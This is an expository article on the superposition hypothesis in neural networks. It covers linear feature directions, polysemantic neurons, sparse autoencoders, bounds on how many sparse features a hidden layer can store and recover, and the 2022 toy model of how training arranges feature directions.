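# Superposition in Neural Networks: What Is Known and Unknown About How Concepts Are Arranged in Hidden Spaces

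## Background: features, directions and the superposition hypothesis

In superposition, a neural network represents concepts along overlapping directions in its hidden space, typically with more concepts than the space has dimensions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, proposed the idea to explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders, which are widely used to split a network's internal state into nameable parts, are based on the same idea. Superposition is still a conjecture for large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), calls it a hypothesis and not an established fact.

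### Activation vectors, neurons and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. For each input, every layer produces a list of numbers called an activation vector. If the vector has m entries, the layer has width m, and each input corresponds to a point in an m-dimensional space called the hidden space.

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token has a vector, called the residual stream, that passes through the whole network. This vector starts as a learned vector for the token. Each layer then adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and the output of a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Apart from some rescaling, the residual stream at any depth is therefore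 the starting vector plus the outputs of all earlier blocks.

The MLP block computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the residual stream vector, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. The usual textbook choice for σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of σ(W₁h + b₁) is an MLP neuron, and a block usually has several times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates.

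The function σ acts on each neuron separately, so there is at least some reason to expect training to align concepts with the neuron axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a set of axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate the whole stream and undo the rotation in the weights that read from it without changing what the network computes. There is therefore no particular reason to expect coordinate 512 of the residual stream, for example, to stand for anything, and a search for concepts there has to consider all directions.

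Word vectors gave an early hint that directions are the right thing to look for. Take the learned vector for "king", subtract the one for "man", add the one for "woman", and the result lies close to the vector for "queen", as though a fixed direction carried gender. The linear representation hypothesis generalises this. Suppose a network represents d properties of its inputs, such as "this text is in French" or "this image contains a dog". Call these properties features, and let fⱼ(x) be the value of feature j on input x, that is, how strongly the property is present. The hypothesis is that every feature has a fixed vector wⱼ in the hidden space, its feature direction, such that

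h(x) ≈ f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … , summed over all d features.

An activation vector is then roughly a weighted sum of directions, with the feature values as weights. The claim is only that the network represents feature values linearly, but it may need many layers to compute them. For example, whether a text is in French is a complicated function of its letters.

The evidence supports a moderate version of the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions. Simple linear classifiers can read many properties off activation vectors, and adding a direction to the activations often shifts a model's behaviour in the expected way. But there are counterexamples, including curved representations, so Barez and colleagues regard the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. The word "feature" is also loosely defined. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions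 and wrote with one of them in mind, that a feature is whatever would get its own neuron in a large enough network. They advised against becoming attached to that definition.

### More features than dimensions

A space of m dimensions holds at most m mutually perpendicular directions. If a network gives directions to more features than that, some of them must overlap, and overlap has a price. The obvious way to read feature i from an activation vector is to take the inner product of the vector with wᵢ. Under the formula above this gives

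⟨wᵢ, h⟩ = ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + the sum, over all other features j, of ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ.

The first term is the value we want, scaled by the squared length of the direction wᵢ. The remaining sum is interference from every other active feature whose direction is not orthogonal to wᵢ.

The superposition hypothesis is the claim that trained networks represent many more features than they have dimensions, even though this causes interference between features. Two facts make it plausible. First, high-dimensional spaces have room for enormous numbers of nearly perpendicular directions, so the interference between any two features can be small. Second, most features are absent from most inputs. Few texts are in French, for example, and fewer mention the Golden Gate Bridge. An absent feature has value zero and causes no interference, so the total comes only from the few features that are active. Without this sparsity,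 nearly perpendicular directions would be of little help, because small amounts of interference from many features would add up to a large amount.

Sparsity can make features recoverable even when they outnumber the dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. It represents red, green and blue as three arrows 120 degrees apart in a plane, so that three features share two dimensions. A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, lands at the point (1/3, 0). A salmon colour with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue lands at the same point, because the green and blue arrows cancel most of the red one. No readout can tell the two apart. If colours may mix at most two of the three primaries, each point in the plane corresponds to a single colour, but this restriction excludes salmon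 and white.

If k is the largest number of features active at once, Ivanitskiy and colleagues summarise the regime as one where k is much smaller than m, m is much smaller than d, and d is much smaller than the number of possible patterns of active features. The number of patterns grows quickly. With 1,000 features and at most three active at once, there are already about 167 million patterns.

Whether a model needs superposition depends on how many features it represents, not on how many exist in the world. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the field's vocabulary, gives the example of an environment with ten million features and a model of width 10,000. The model doesn't need superposition if it represents only ten of the features, but it must use superposition to represent a million of them linearly.

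*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition more precisely, using two conditions. Each feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other feature in the set, and a single readout must recover all the features to within a chosen tolerance. The paper measures recovery by R², which is one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the feature's variance. Perfect recovery scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. The recovery condition excludes sets of overlapping directions from which the feature values can no longer be recovered. Two overlapping features in a space with many dimensions can also satisfy this definition, but the case of interest is the one with more recoverable features than dimensions.

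### Two features in one dimension

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out the smallest case in full in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The hidden space is a single number h. Two features, f₁ and f₂, are independent, and each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The first has direction +1 and the second has direction −1, so h = f₁ − f₂.

One readout estimates the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). The other is the best linear rule, which estimates the first feature as p + h/2.

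| Active features | Probability | h | ReLU readout of (f₁, f₂) | Best linear estimate of f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (1−p)² | 0 | (0, 0) | p |
| first only | p(1−p) | +1 | (1, 0) | p + 1/2 |
| second only | p(1−p) | −1 | (0, 1) | p − 1/2 |
| both | p² | 0 | (0, 0) | p |

The ReLU readout is exact in the first three rows. It fails only when both features are active, because they cancel and the result looks like an empty input. The average squared error for each feature is therefore p². The variance of a feature that is 1 with probability p is p(1−p), so

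R² = 1 − p² / (p(1−p)) = 1 − p/(1−p).

This is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. As the features become rarer, one dimension gets arbitrarily close to holding two of them.

The linear rule's error on the first feature is (f₁ + f₂)/2 − p. The variance of this error is p(1−p)/2, half the variance of the feature itself, so R² is 1/2 whatever the value of p. The number h contains equal amounts of both features, and a linear rule cannot remove the unwanted half, whereas the ReLU removes it by sign. Prieto and colleagues use "non-linear superposition" for features that only a nonlinear readout can recover to the required tolerance, and "linear superposition" for features that a linear readout can recover to that tolerance. The distinction matters in practice because a linear classifier is the most common test of whether a network represents something, and here it would return a mediocre score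 for a feature that the network stores almost perfectly.

The alternative to sharing is to devote the whole dimension to the first feature and always report the second as absent. This gives a total squared error of p, against 2p² for sharing, so sharing is better when p is below 1/2. If the alternative instead reports the second feature's average, p, its error is p(1−p), and sharing is better only when p is below 1/3. Either way, sharing is better for sufficiently rare features. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on a version of this problem and found the opposed pair among the solutions, with an abrupt switch between strategies as they varied how sparse and how important the features were.

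### Polysemantic neurons

Researchers began looking for superposition because neurons are hard to label. A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated properties. For example, one vision model has a neuron that fires for both poetry and dice. Such neurons are not rare. When OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the older model GPT-2, the explanations accounted for more than half of a neuron's variance in only 5,203 cases. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites this figure along with similar results from other models.

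If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature. But neurons can also be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several features, when there are no more features than neurons. For example, suppose two features lie along the axes of two neurons, so that each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both feature directions by 45 degrees turns them into (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2. The first neuron's activation is then (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and the second's is (f₁ + f₂)/√2, so both neurons are polysemantic. The two directions are still perpendicular, and the inner product of h with either of them still returns that feature's value exactly. The rotation makes the neurons polysemantic by changing how the features align with the neuron axes, but it doesn't create superposition, because that depends on the angles between the feature directions,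 which stay the same.

Real networks could end up in such a state in several ways. The essay suggests that training may stop at a good but untidy solution, or that a neuron may track a blend of two properties that usually occur together. Sometimes the task calls for mixing. A small ReLU network can approximate the product of two numbers x and y by squaring x + y and x − y and taking the difference, so a researcher who varied x and y one at a time would find neurons that respond to both, although the problem has only two dimensions. Barez and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and colleagues, in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature to have its own. The essay's author still expects superposition to cause a substantial share of the polysemanticity found in practice. But counting polysemantic neurons cannot show how large that share is,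 and researchers still dispute whether trained networks are in superposition.

### Sparse autoencoders and their ancestry

If neurons are the wrong units, researchers need a way to find the right directions, which they don't know in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a much simpler network that learns candidate directions from the first network's activation vectors. Its encoder multiplies an activation vector by a table of weights and applies a ReLU, which yields a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each entry in the list is called a latent and has its own direction. The decoder adds up the directions of the active latents, weighted by their values, and training pushes the sum to match the original vector while keeping the latents' activity low. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on the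 residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and one latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. The decoder's sum is the formula of the linear representation hypothesis, with learned directions in place of the unknown ones. Learning a dictionary of more directions than the space has dimensions makes sense only if the network stores more features than dimensions, with a few active at a time. The method therefore presupposes superposition and does little to prove it, since, as Barez and colleagues note, dictionary methods can return interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

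The idea behind the method is older than the hypothesis. Neuroscientists had long argued over whether the brain gives each concept its own cell. The "grandmother cell", which would respond only to one's grandmother, began as a joke, and the neurons that became famous for responding to pictures of Jennifer Aniston also responded to her *Friends* co-star Lisa Kudrow. In the 1980s Geoffrey Hinton and others described artificial networks in which a concept is a pattern across many units. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding, which represents each image as a sum of a few elements from a learned dictionary, on natural images. The elements resembled the patterns to which cells in the visual cortex respond. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) counts superposition in visual data, under a different name, among the founding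 observations of computational neuroscience. In the 2000s, mathematicians working on compressed sensing studied the related problem of recovering a long list of mostly zeros from far fewer measurements than the list has entries.

The first clear application to language came from Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*. The word "tie" can mean a piece of clothing, a drawn match or the act of fastening, but standard methods give it one vector. They argued that this vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors that the separate senses would have had. Under a simple statistical model of how text arises, they proved this for two senses, with each weight equal to that sense's share of the word's occurrences. They then merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words, retrained the word vectors and compared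 the results with the predicted sums. For GloVe, a common type of word vector, the cosine similarity between the two (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular) was 0.91 with a thousand merged pairs and 0.77 with thirty thousand.

Recovering the senses from the sum was harder, because one vector can be written as a sum of others in infinitely many ways. Arora and colleagues addressed this by making all words share a dictionary of about 2,000 directions, called "discourse atoms", and allowing only a few per word. The clothing sense of "tie", for example, uses an atom that "shoe" and "jacket" also use. They set the dictionary size and the number of atoms per word in advance. SAEs use the same approach, and the need to make such choices has persisted.

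In 2022, Elhage and colleagues studied superposition using artificial data whose sparse features were known in advance. They trained small networks to compress these features into a narrow layer and reconstruct them with a ReLU, then inspected the learned directions. When features were common, the networks kept the most important ones on perpendicular directions and dropped the rest, but when features were rare, the networks stored more of them than the layer had dimensions. This showed that superposition can arise from ordinary training, though in networks far simpler than a language model. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) cites the work that followed as an example of theory leading to tools, because researchers used compressed sensing and dictionary learning from applied mathematics to develop sparse autoencoders. These worked on a one-layer transformer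 by 2023 and on Claude 3 Sonnet by May 2024.

### What a complete theory would have to predict

The tools are more advanced than the theory. A complete theory would first have to predict, from a description of the data and the task, which features a network of a given width stores and which it drops. In the two-feature example, the answer depends only on p. In a language model, features differ in how often they occur, how much they matter to the task and how they depend on one another, and no one has a list of the features.

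It would also predict the angles between feature directions. The Gram matrix, the table of inner products ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ between all pairs of these directions, fixes their arrangement up to a rotation and determines how much each feature interferes with every other. For features that are not all alike, Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they were "far from a comprehensive theory" of the geometry. In 2026, Prieto and colleagues still described understanding of this geometry as limited.

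The sharpest theorems about how a network reads features take the directions as given. Ivanitskiy and colleagues, for instance, start from a fixed set of directions and prove how many features can be active at once before a ReLU readout misidentifies which ones they are. These theorems don't address which directions training would produce. For computation, a later layer usually needs new features made from the old values rather than the old values themselves, and Shi and colleagues treat the width required for this separately from the width required for storage.

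Last, a theory would specify how much of each direction to add to get a desired effect. Adding a multiple of a direction to a model's activations while it runs is called steering, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, describes the current technique as often brittle and unreliable. Interference may be one reason. Adding αwᵢ raises the inner-product reading of feature i by α‖wᵢ‖², but it also shifts the reading of every other feature j by α⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩. In the one-dimensional example, adding 1 to h switches on the first feature when nothing is active. If the second feature is active, h starts at −1, so adding 1 brings it to zero, where neither feature is detected. Adding 2 switches the first feature on, but the second is lost. The right amount therefore depends on what else the network is representing at that moment, which in a large model includes features whose directions nobody has measured.

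## How many concepts fit in a hidden space, and how they can be read back

The number of features a layer can hold depends on its width and on how the features are read back. A layer has room for many nearly perpendicular directions, but far fewer features can be active at once and still be recovered correctly. That smaller number depends on the recovery method and on whether the method must work for every combination of active features or only for most of them. The running example below is a layer of width m = 4,096 with d = 1,000,000 features, 64 of them active at a time.

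The simple operations that a network layer performs limit how many features can be read back from a vector before the vector runs out of capacity to store information. Specifying which 64 of a million features are active takes about 980 bits, which a vector of 4,096 numbers can carry with a quarter of a bit per number.

### Signal and interference in a linear readout

The readout in the previous section took the inner product of the activation vector with the feature's own direction. A linear classifier or a later layer can use some other vector. Let vᵢ be the vector that reads feature i, and let ξ be the part of the activation vector that the features don't account for. Shi and colleagues split the reading into three terms:

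⟨vᵢ, h⟩ = ⟨vᵢ, wᵢ⟩ fᵢ + the sum, over all other features j, of ⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ + ⟨vᵢ, ξ⟩.

The first two terms are the signal and the interference, as before, and the third is a residual. Interference now depends on how much one feature's readout vector overlaps with the other features' directions, so the directions can overlap heavily without interfering. For example, let two features have directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), whose inner product is 0.8. The readout vectors (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3) recover both values exactly, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's direction. However, both vectors have length 5/3, so they amplify any residual.

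*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) gives an extreme example. It starts with nearly perpendicular directions, then adds one common vector to every feature direction and a different common vector to every readout. The feature directions become almost parallel to one another, and each is almost perpendicular to its own readout, yet the readouts still work. Readouts can no longer differ from their feature directions if all vectors have length 1 and the permitted error goes to zero. Without those constraints, a sparse autoencoder's encoder and decoder can have different vectors for the same latent without either being wrong.

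Cancelling interference between features exactly requires their directions to be linearly independent, and at most m directions can be linearly independent in a space of m dimensions. So with more features than dimensions, some interference always remains.

### The least possible overlap

Suppose that all d directions have length 1 and that each feature's own direction serves as its readout. The Gram matrix then has ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to d. Its rank is at most m, so at most m of the eigenvalues differ from zero. The sum of the squares of all its entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when m eigenvalues are equal to d/m. The smallest value is therefore m(d/m)² = d²/m. The diagonal contributes d of this, which leaves

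sum of ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩² over all i ≠ j ≥ d²/m − d = d(d−m)/m.

The sum has d(d−1) terms. The largest overlap is at least the root of the average square, so

largest |⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩| ≥ √( (d−m) / (m(d−1)) ).

This second inequality is the Welch bound. The largest overlap in a set of unit directions is called its coherence. Directions that attain the first bound form a tight frame, meaning they spread evenly over the space. A set attains the Welch bound as well only if every pair of directions has the same overlap, ignoring sign. Such a set is called an equiangular tight frame.

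For m = 4,096 and d = 1,000,000, the Welch bound is about 0.0156. Once the number of features d is much larger than m, the bound levels off at 1/√m, here 1/64, so adding more features barely changes it. If a code attains this bound and 64 features are active with value 1, each adds 0.0156 or −0.0156 to the reading of an inactive feature. If all the signs are positive, the total is about 1, the same reading an active feature would give. If the signs are random, the total is typically about √64 × 0.0156 = 0.125, which is easy to distinguish from 1. Most of the differences between the theorems below depend on which of these two cases they have to cover.

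Equiangular tight frames exist only for special combinations of m and d. Ivanitskiy and colleagues use the classical result that, unless d is m + 1 or 2m, one divided by the coherence must be an odd integer. In the running example, that value would be 64.13, so no such frame exists. Random directions do nearly as well on average as such a frame would, with a typical overlap of about 1/64. But a million directions form half a trillion pairs, and the largest overlap among them is about 0.11.

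The first bound also holds when the readout vectors are chosen separately from the feature directions. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove the same inequality for the overlaps ⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩, provided that every readout returns its own feature at full strength, so that ⟨vᵢ, wᵢ⟩ = 1. The proof uses only the facts that the matrix of overlaps has rank at most m and that its diagonal sums to d. They also derive the readout that minimizes each feature's total squared interference in a given code. The minimum for feature i is 1/ℓᵢ − 1, where ℓᵢ = wᵢᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹wᵢ is the feature's leverage and W is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions. The leverages always sum to m, so the average interference is lowest when they all equal m/d.

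Reporting every feature at less than full strength can reduce a readout's squared error further, but only slightly. For uncorrelated features with equal variance, Shi and colleagues show that every linear readout leaves a total squared error of at least (d − m) times that variance. The average R² is therefore at most m/d, however sparse the features are. This limit is 1/2 for two features in one dimension, as in the previous section, and 0.4 percent for the running example. The low figure mostly reflects how R² treats rare features. A feature that is almost always zero has a tiny variance, so small errors on the inputs where it is absent outweigh the signal. Setting every reading below a cut-off to zero removes most of those errors.

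### Why nearly perpendicular directions are not enough

Coin flips are enough to show that a space has room for exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions. Set each coordinate of each direction to +1/√m or −1/√m at random. The inner product of two such directions is an average of m random signs, and by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, it exceeds μ in absolute value with probability at most 2exp(−mμ²/2). There are fewer than d²/2 pairs. The probability that any pair exceeds μ is therefore below d² exp(−mμ²/2), and a suitable set of directions must exist whenever

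d ≤ exp(mμ²/4).

With m = 4,096 dimensions, an allowed overlap of 0.1 gives about 28,000 directions, and an allowed overlap of 0.2 gives about 6 × 10¹⁷. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 also implies that a space can hold many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. It states that a random projection of a set of points nearly preserves all the distances between them if the number of dimensions it projects to is proportional to the logarithm of the number of points. Projecting d perpendicular unit vectors this way therefore gives d nearly perpendicular ones.

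But these counts concern pairs of directions, and an activation vector is a sum of many. With overlaps of up to 0.2, five active features can already add up to a false reading of 1. The three colour directions at 120 degrees, from the previous section, show the problem in its purest form. Each pair has inner product −1/2, so the total squared overlap is 6 × 1/4 = 3/2, which is exactly d(d−m)/m, and the coherence is exactly the Welch bound. No three directions in a plane are better spread. Suppose the readout takes inner products and applies a ReLU:

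| Active features, each with value 1 | Inner products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| first only | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| first and second | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| all three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the readout recovers its value exactly. When two are active, the readout identifies them correctly but returns half their values. When all three are active, their directions sum to zero, so no decoder can distinguish the input from one with no active features.

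The same thing can happen with almost perpendicular directions. In 4,096 dimensions, the 4,097 corners of a regular simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, have pairwise overlaps of only −1/4,096 but also sum to zero. This is harmless in practice because the collision requires all 4,097 features to be active at once. The useful measure of a set of directions is therefore how many features must be active before two different patterns give the same vector, or vectors too similar for the readout to separate.

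Meeting the bound on total overlap doesn't answer that question either. Borobia and colleagues give the example of a code that repeats one perpendicular basis several times. It meets the bound exactly, but some features have identical directions, so no readout can determine which of them is active.

### Recovering every combination of active features

Garg and colleagues ask how wide a layer must be for one fixed linear map to recover every feature's value to within ε. The map must work for every combination of feature values between −1 and 1 in which at most k are nonzero. The designer may choose both the feature directions and the readout vectors.

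If every overlap is below ε/k, then k active features contribute less than ε in total, even when all their contributions have the same sign. Setting μ = ε/k in the formula above shows that, with the coin-flip construction, a width of order k² log d is sufficient for fixed ε. This guarantee is weak at the sizes in the running example. With an error limit of 1/2, which lets a cut-off separate 0 from 1, a width of 4,096 covers only four active features. Covering 64 by the same argument would take a width of about 905,000, close to the million dimensions needed to give each feature its own.

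The main result is that no choice of directions and readouts improves much on this, because the width m must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(d/k). The proof uses the d-by-d table of overlaps ⟨vᵢ, wⱼ⟩, whose diagonal entries are close to 1 and whose rank is at most m. A theorem of Noga Alon implies that if m is too small, such a table has an off-diagonal entry larger than ε/k in magnitude, which means that two features interfere. Garg and colleagues apply this to every group of about d/(4k) features, so each group contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a standard result in graph theory, then implies that interfering pairs are so common that some readout picks up more than ε/k in magnitude from each of at least 2k other features. At least k of those contributions have the same sign, so activating k of the corresponding features together produces an error larger than ε.

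A single layer of ReLU neurons does no better. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for features that are either 0 or 1 when each readout may have its own cut-off and only has to indicate whether its feature is present. Adding an offset and any increasing activation function therefore does not change the order of growth.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study this presence-or-absence problem for given directions. Features are 0 or 1, the readout is ReLU(Wᵀh + b) with an offset bᵢ for each feature, and recovery succeeds if exactly the active features have positive outputs. Call the largest workable number of active features k(W). For unit directions they prove that k active features are safe, whatever the combination, exactly when every feature i satisfies

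(sum of its k largest positive overlaps) + (sum of the sizes of its k − 1 largest negative overlaps) < 1.

The highest reading that feature i can have while inactive is the sum of its k largest positive overlaps. Its lowest reading while active is 1 minus the total magnitude of its k − 1 most negative overlaps. A suitable offset exists if the lowest active reading is larger than the highest inactive one. One can check this condition directly from the Gram matrix, whereas the corresponding condition in compressed sensing is hard to verify for a given set of directions.

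In an equiangular tight frame, all overlaps have the same size μ, and the condition becomes (2k − 1)μ < 1. This assumes that every feature has enough overlaps of both signs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that at least one feature does whenever d > m + 1, which is enough to make the limit exact. With μ = 0.0156, the limit would be 32 active features. For random Gaussian directions, they prove, with probability at least 90 percent, a lower limit of order √(m/log d) and an upper limit of order √m. The constants leave a wide gap, so in the running example the theorem places the true limit between 2 and 215.

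The worst combinations of active features can be much harder to read back than ordinary ones. Ivanitskiy and colleagues plot a frame of 50 directions in 25 dimensions for which correct readout is guaranteed only up to three active features, yet the readout correctly recovers a pattern of six.

### Recovering most combinations

An adversary who can see a set of random directions can choose, for one feature, the 64 others that overlap with it most. In the running example, their interference adds up to about 4. If the choice of active features doesn't depend on the directions, positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, and the interference has a standard deviation of √(k/m) = 0.125. Because this standard deviation grows with the square root of k, the required width has a factor of k instead of the k² in the worst case.

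Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proves this for random unit directions and a linear readout. For any fixed set of k active features with values between −1 and 1, and without noise, every reading is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ).

With ε = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, a width of 4,096 is enough for 26 active features. This does not contradict the lower bound of Garg and colleagues, because Vompa fixes the active features before drawing the directions, while Garg and colleagues require one set of directions to work for every combination of active features.

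Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a similar result for the ReLU readout without assuming random directions. Each feature is active independently with probability p. They choose the offset bᵢ so that it subtracts half the squared length of wᵢ and the average interference. For unit directions, the number that goes into the ReLU is then

(fᵢ − 1/2) + the sum, over all other features j, of ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩(fⱼ − p).

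The readout is correct for feature i whenever the sum is smaller than 1/2 in size. For a tight frame, this holds for all features at once with probability at least 1 − δ if the average number of active features is at most

m × ( 1/(8 ln(2d/δ)) − μ/6 ).

When the coherence μ is much smaller than 1/log d, the limit is of order m/log d, compared with √m in the worst case. But the μ/6 term matters at realistic sizes. In the running example, with δ = 0.01 and the smallest coherence the Welch bound allows, the theorem allows an average of 16 active features. Random directions have a coherence of about 0.11, which makes the expression negative, so the theorem gives no guarantee for them at this width.

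For random directions there is a sharper answer. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, determine the width at which a readout with a common cut-off changes from almost always failing to almost always identifying all the active features. Measured in standard deviations, the largest of the roughly d interference terms on inactive features is about √(2 ln(d−k)), and the largest downward error among the k active features is about √(2 ln k). Both have to fit into the gap of 1 between an inactive and an active feature, and one standard deviation is √(k/m). Solving for the width gives

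m = k ( √(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(d−k)) )².

For m = 4,096 and d = 1,000,000, the formula gives about 62 active features. This figure is approximate because the formula is exact only in the limit of large k and d/k.

The cut-off has to be higher than the midpoint because inactive features far outnumber active ones. With 64 active features and a cut-off of 0.5, an inactive feature causes a false alarm only when its interference reaches four standard deviations. That is rare for any one feature, but a million features produce about 32 false alarms per input. Raising the cut-off to 0.65 reduces this to about 0.1, but misses an average of about 0.16 active features per input.

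### Searching for the sparsest explanation

All of these readouts treat each feature separately. A decoder can do better by considering the features together. Matching pursuit, one of the simplest methods, finds the feature with the strongest reading, subtracts its contribution from the activation vector, and repeats this on the remainder. Subtracting a correctly identified feature stops it from interfering with the others.

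Compressed sensing usually uses a different method, basis pursuit. Of all the lists of feature values that reproduce the activation vector exactly, it picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to be sparse. A width of order k log(d/k) is enough for basis pursuit to exactly recover every list with at most k nonzero values. This width grows roughly in proportion to k, even though the guarantee covers every combination.

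The guarantee requires the restricted isometry property, which means that the map from feature values to activation vectors nearly preserves the length of every sufficiently sparse list of values. If two different lists with k nonzero values gave the same activation vector, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero values and would map to zero, which the property rules out. The three directions at 120 degrees violate the property for lists with three nonzero values. Random directions have it with high probability when the width is of order k log(d/k).

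Li and colleagues compare their result with known thresholds for random directions and typical combinations. The Lasso, a variant of basis pursuit that tolerates noise, needs a width of about 2k ln(d−k) to identify the active features. Basis pursuit needs about 2k ln(d/k) when the values are nonnegative and noise-free. The last column of the table applies each result to the running example.

| Readout | Combinations covered | Width needed | Active features at m = 4,096, d = 1,000,000 |
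|---|---|---|---|
| linear map, coin-flip directions | all | order k² log d | 4 |
| ReLU, equiangular tight frame | all | about 4k² | 32, if such a frame existed |
| common cut-off, random directions | most | k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(d−k)))² | about 62 |
| Lasso, random directions | most | about 2k ln(d−k) | about 150 |
| basis pursuit, random directions | most | about 2k ln(d/k) | about 250 |

The rows are not a strict ranking, because the first figure is what one simple proof guarantees and the last three are approximate limits. Still, a better decoder recovers several times more features from the same vector. A single network layer cannot run an iterative search, but several layers might. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry out procedures of this kind. If trained models do this, they could use features that a linear classifier or the one-step encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder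 cannot read.

### Conditions behind the theorems

Nearly all of these results take the feature directions as known and assume exact sparsity. This means that inactive features are exactly zero, and that either at most k features are active or each is active with a small fixed probability. A million features with small nonzero values would add interference that none of the formulas include. The theorems about presence and absence also assume that all active features have the same strength. A feature at a tenth of full strength would fall below the cut-off and be read as absent.

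Dictionaries in use can fall well outside these conditions. Borobia and colleagues examined some sparse autoencoders for Pythia-160m, a small language model of width 768. These have up to about 65,000 latents, of which 64 are active at a time. By the formula of Li and colleagues, identifying 64 equally strong features among about 65,000 random directions, with the same cut-off for every feature, would require a width of about 3,700. For such a dictionary, it therefore cannot all be true that the latents are equally strong features, that their directions are random, and that a single cut-off reads them without error.

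Training does not necessarily find the codes that the theorems describe. Borobia and colleagues compared 40 matrices from released models (24 sparse autoencoder decoders and 16 MLP output matrices) with random directions of the same shape. For each, they calculated the lowest average squared interference that any full-strength linear readout could achieve. Random directions came within 0.05 percent of the theoretical minimum, so being close to the minimum does not show that a network has learned an efficient arrangement. All 40 matrices were further from it, by between 0.6 and 20 percent. Sparse autoencoders trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy of one of the models stayed within 0.7 percent in all ten layers tested, which suggests that the extra interference comes from what the model had learned.

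## Which arrangements training selects when concepts are independent

The theorems above determine how many features a readout can recover for a given set of directions. In a trained network, the directions come from gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Most of what researchers know about the directions it produces comes from Elhage and colleagues' 2022 toy model and later variations on it. The features in this section are independent of one another. Correlated features, which behave differently, come next.

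### The 2022 toy model

The model squeezes d feature values through a layer of width m and tries to reconstruct them:

1. Each feature fᵢ is zero with probability 1 − p. Otherwise its value is uniformly random between 0 and 1.
2. The hidden vector is h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … , summed over all d features. Training sets the directions wᵢ.
3. The estimate of feature i is ReLU(⟨wᵢ, h⟩ + bᵢ), where bᵢ is a learned offset.
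4. The loss is the average over inputs of the sum of Iᵢ(fᵢ − estimate)². The experimenter chooses the weight Iᵢ, called the feature's importance.

The readout is tied, which means that it reads each feature along the same direction that stores it.

Sparsity changes the best solution only when the model has a ReLU. Without one, the model gives the m most important features perpendicular directions whatever the value of p, and outputs the average value of each remaining feature. In one experiment with the ReLU, Elhage and colleagues gave the model five features of unequal importance and two dimensions. When every feature was always active, the model stored the two most important ones at right angles. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs and dropped the least important. At 90 percent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

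The loss on inputs with a single active feature explains most of this, because few inputs have more than one active feature when p is small enough. Suppose that feature i is active with value 1, all importances are 1 and all offsets are zero. The squared error is

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)² + the sum, over all other features j, of ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩)².

The first term falls as the model stores feature i more fully, and the second is interference. Without the ReLU, the second term would include the square of every overlap, and storing more than m features would never help. With the ReLU, only positive overlaps add to the loss. If the stored directions all have length 1, minimising the second term resembles the Thomson problem, the physics problem of arranging charges that repel each other on a sphere.

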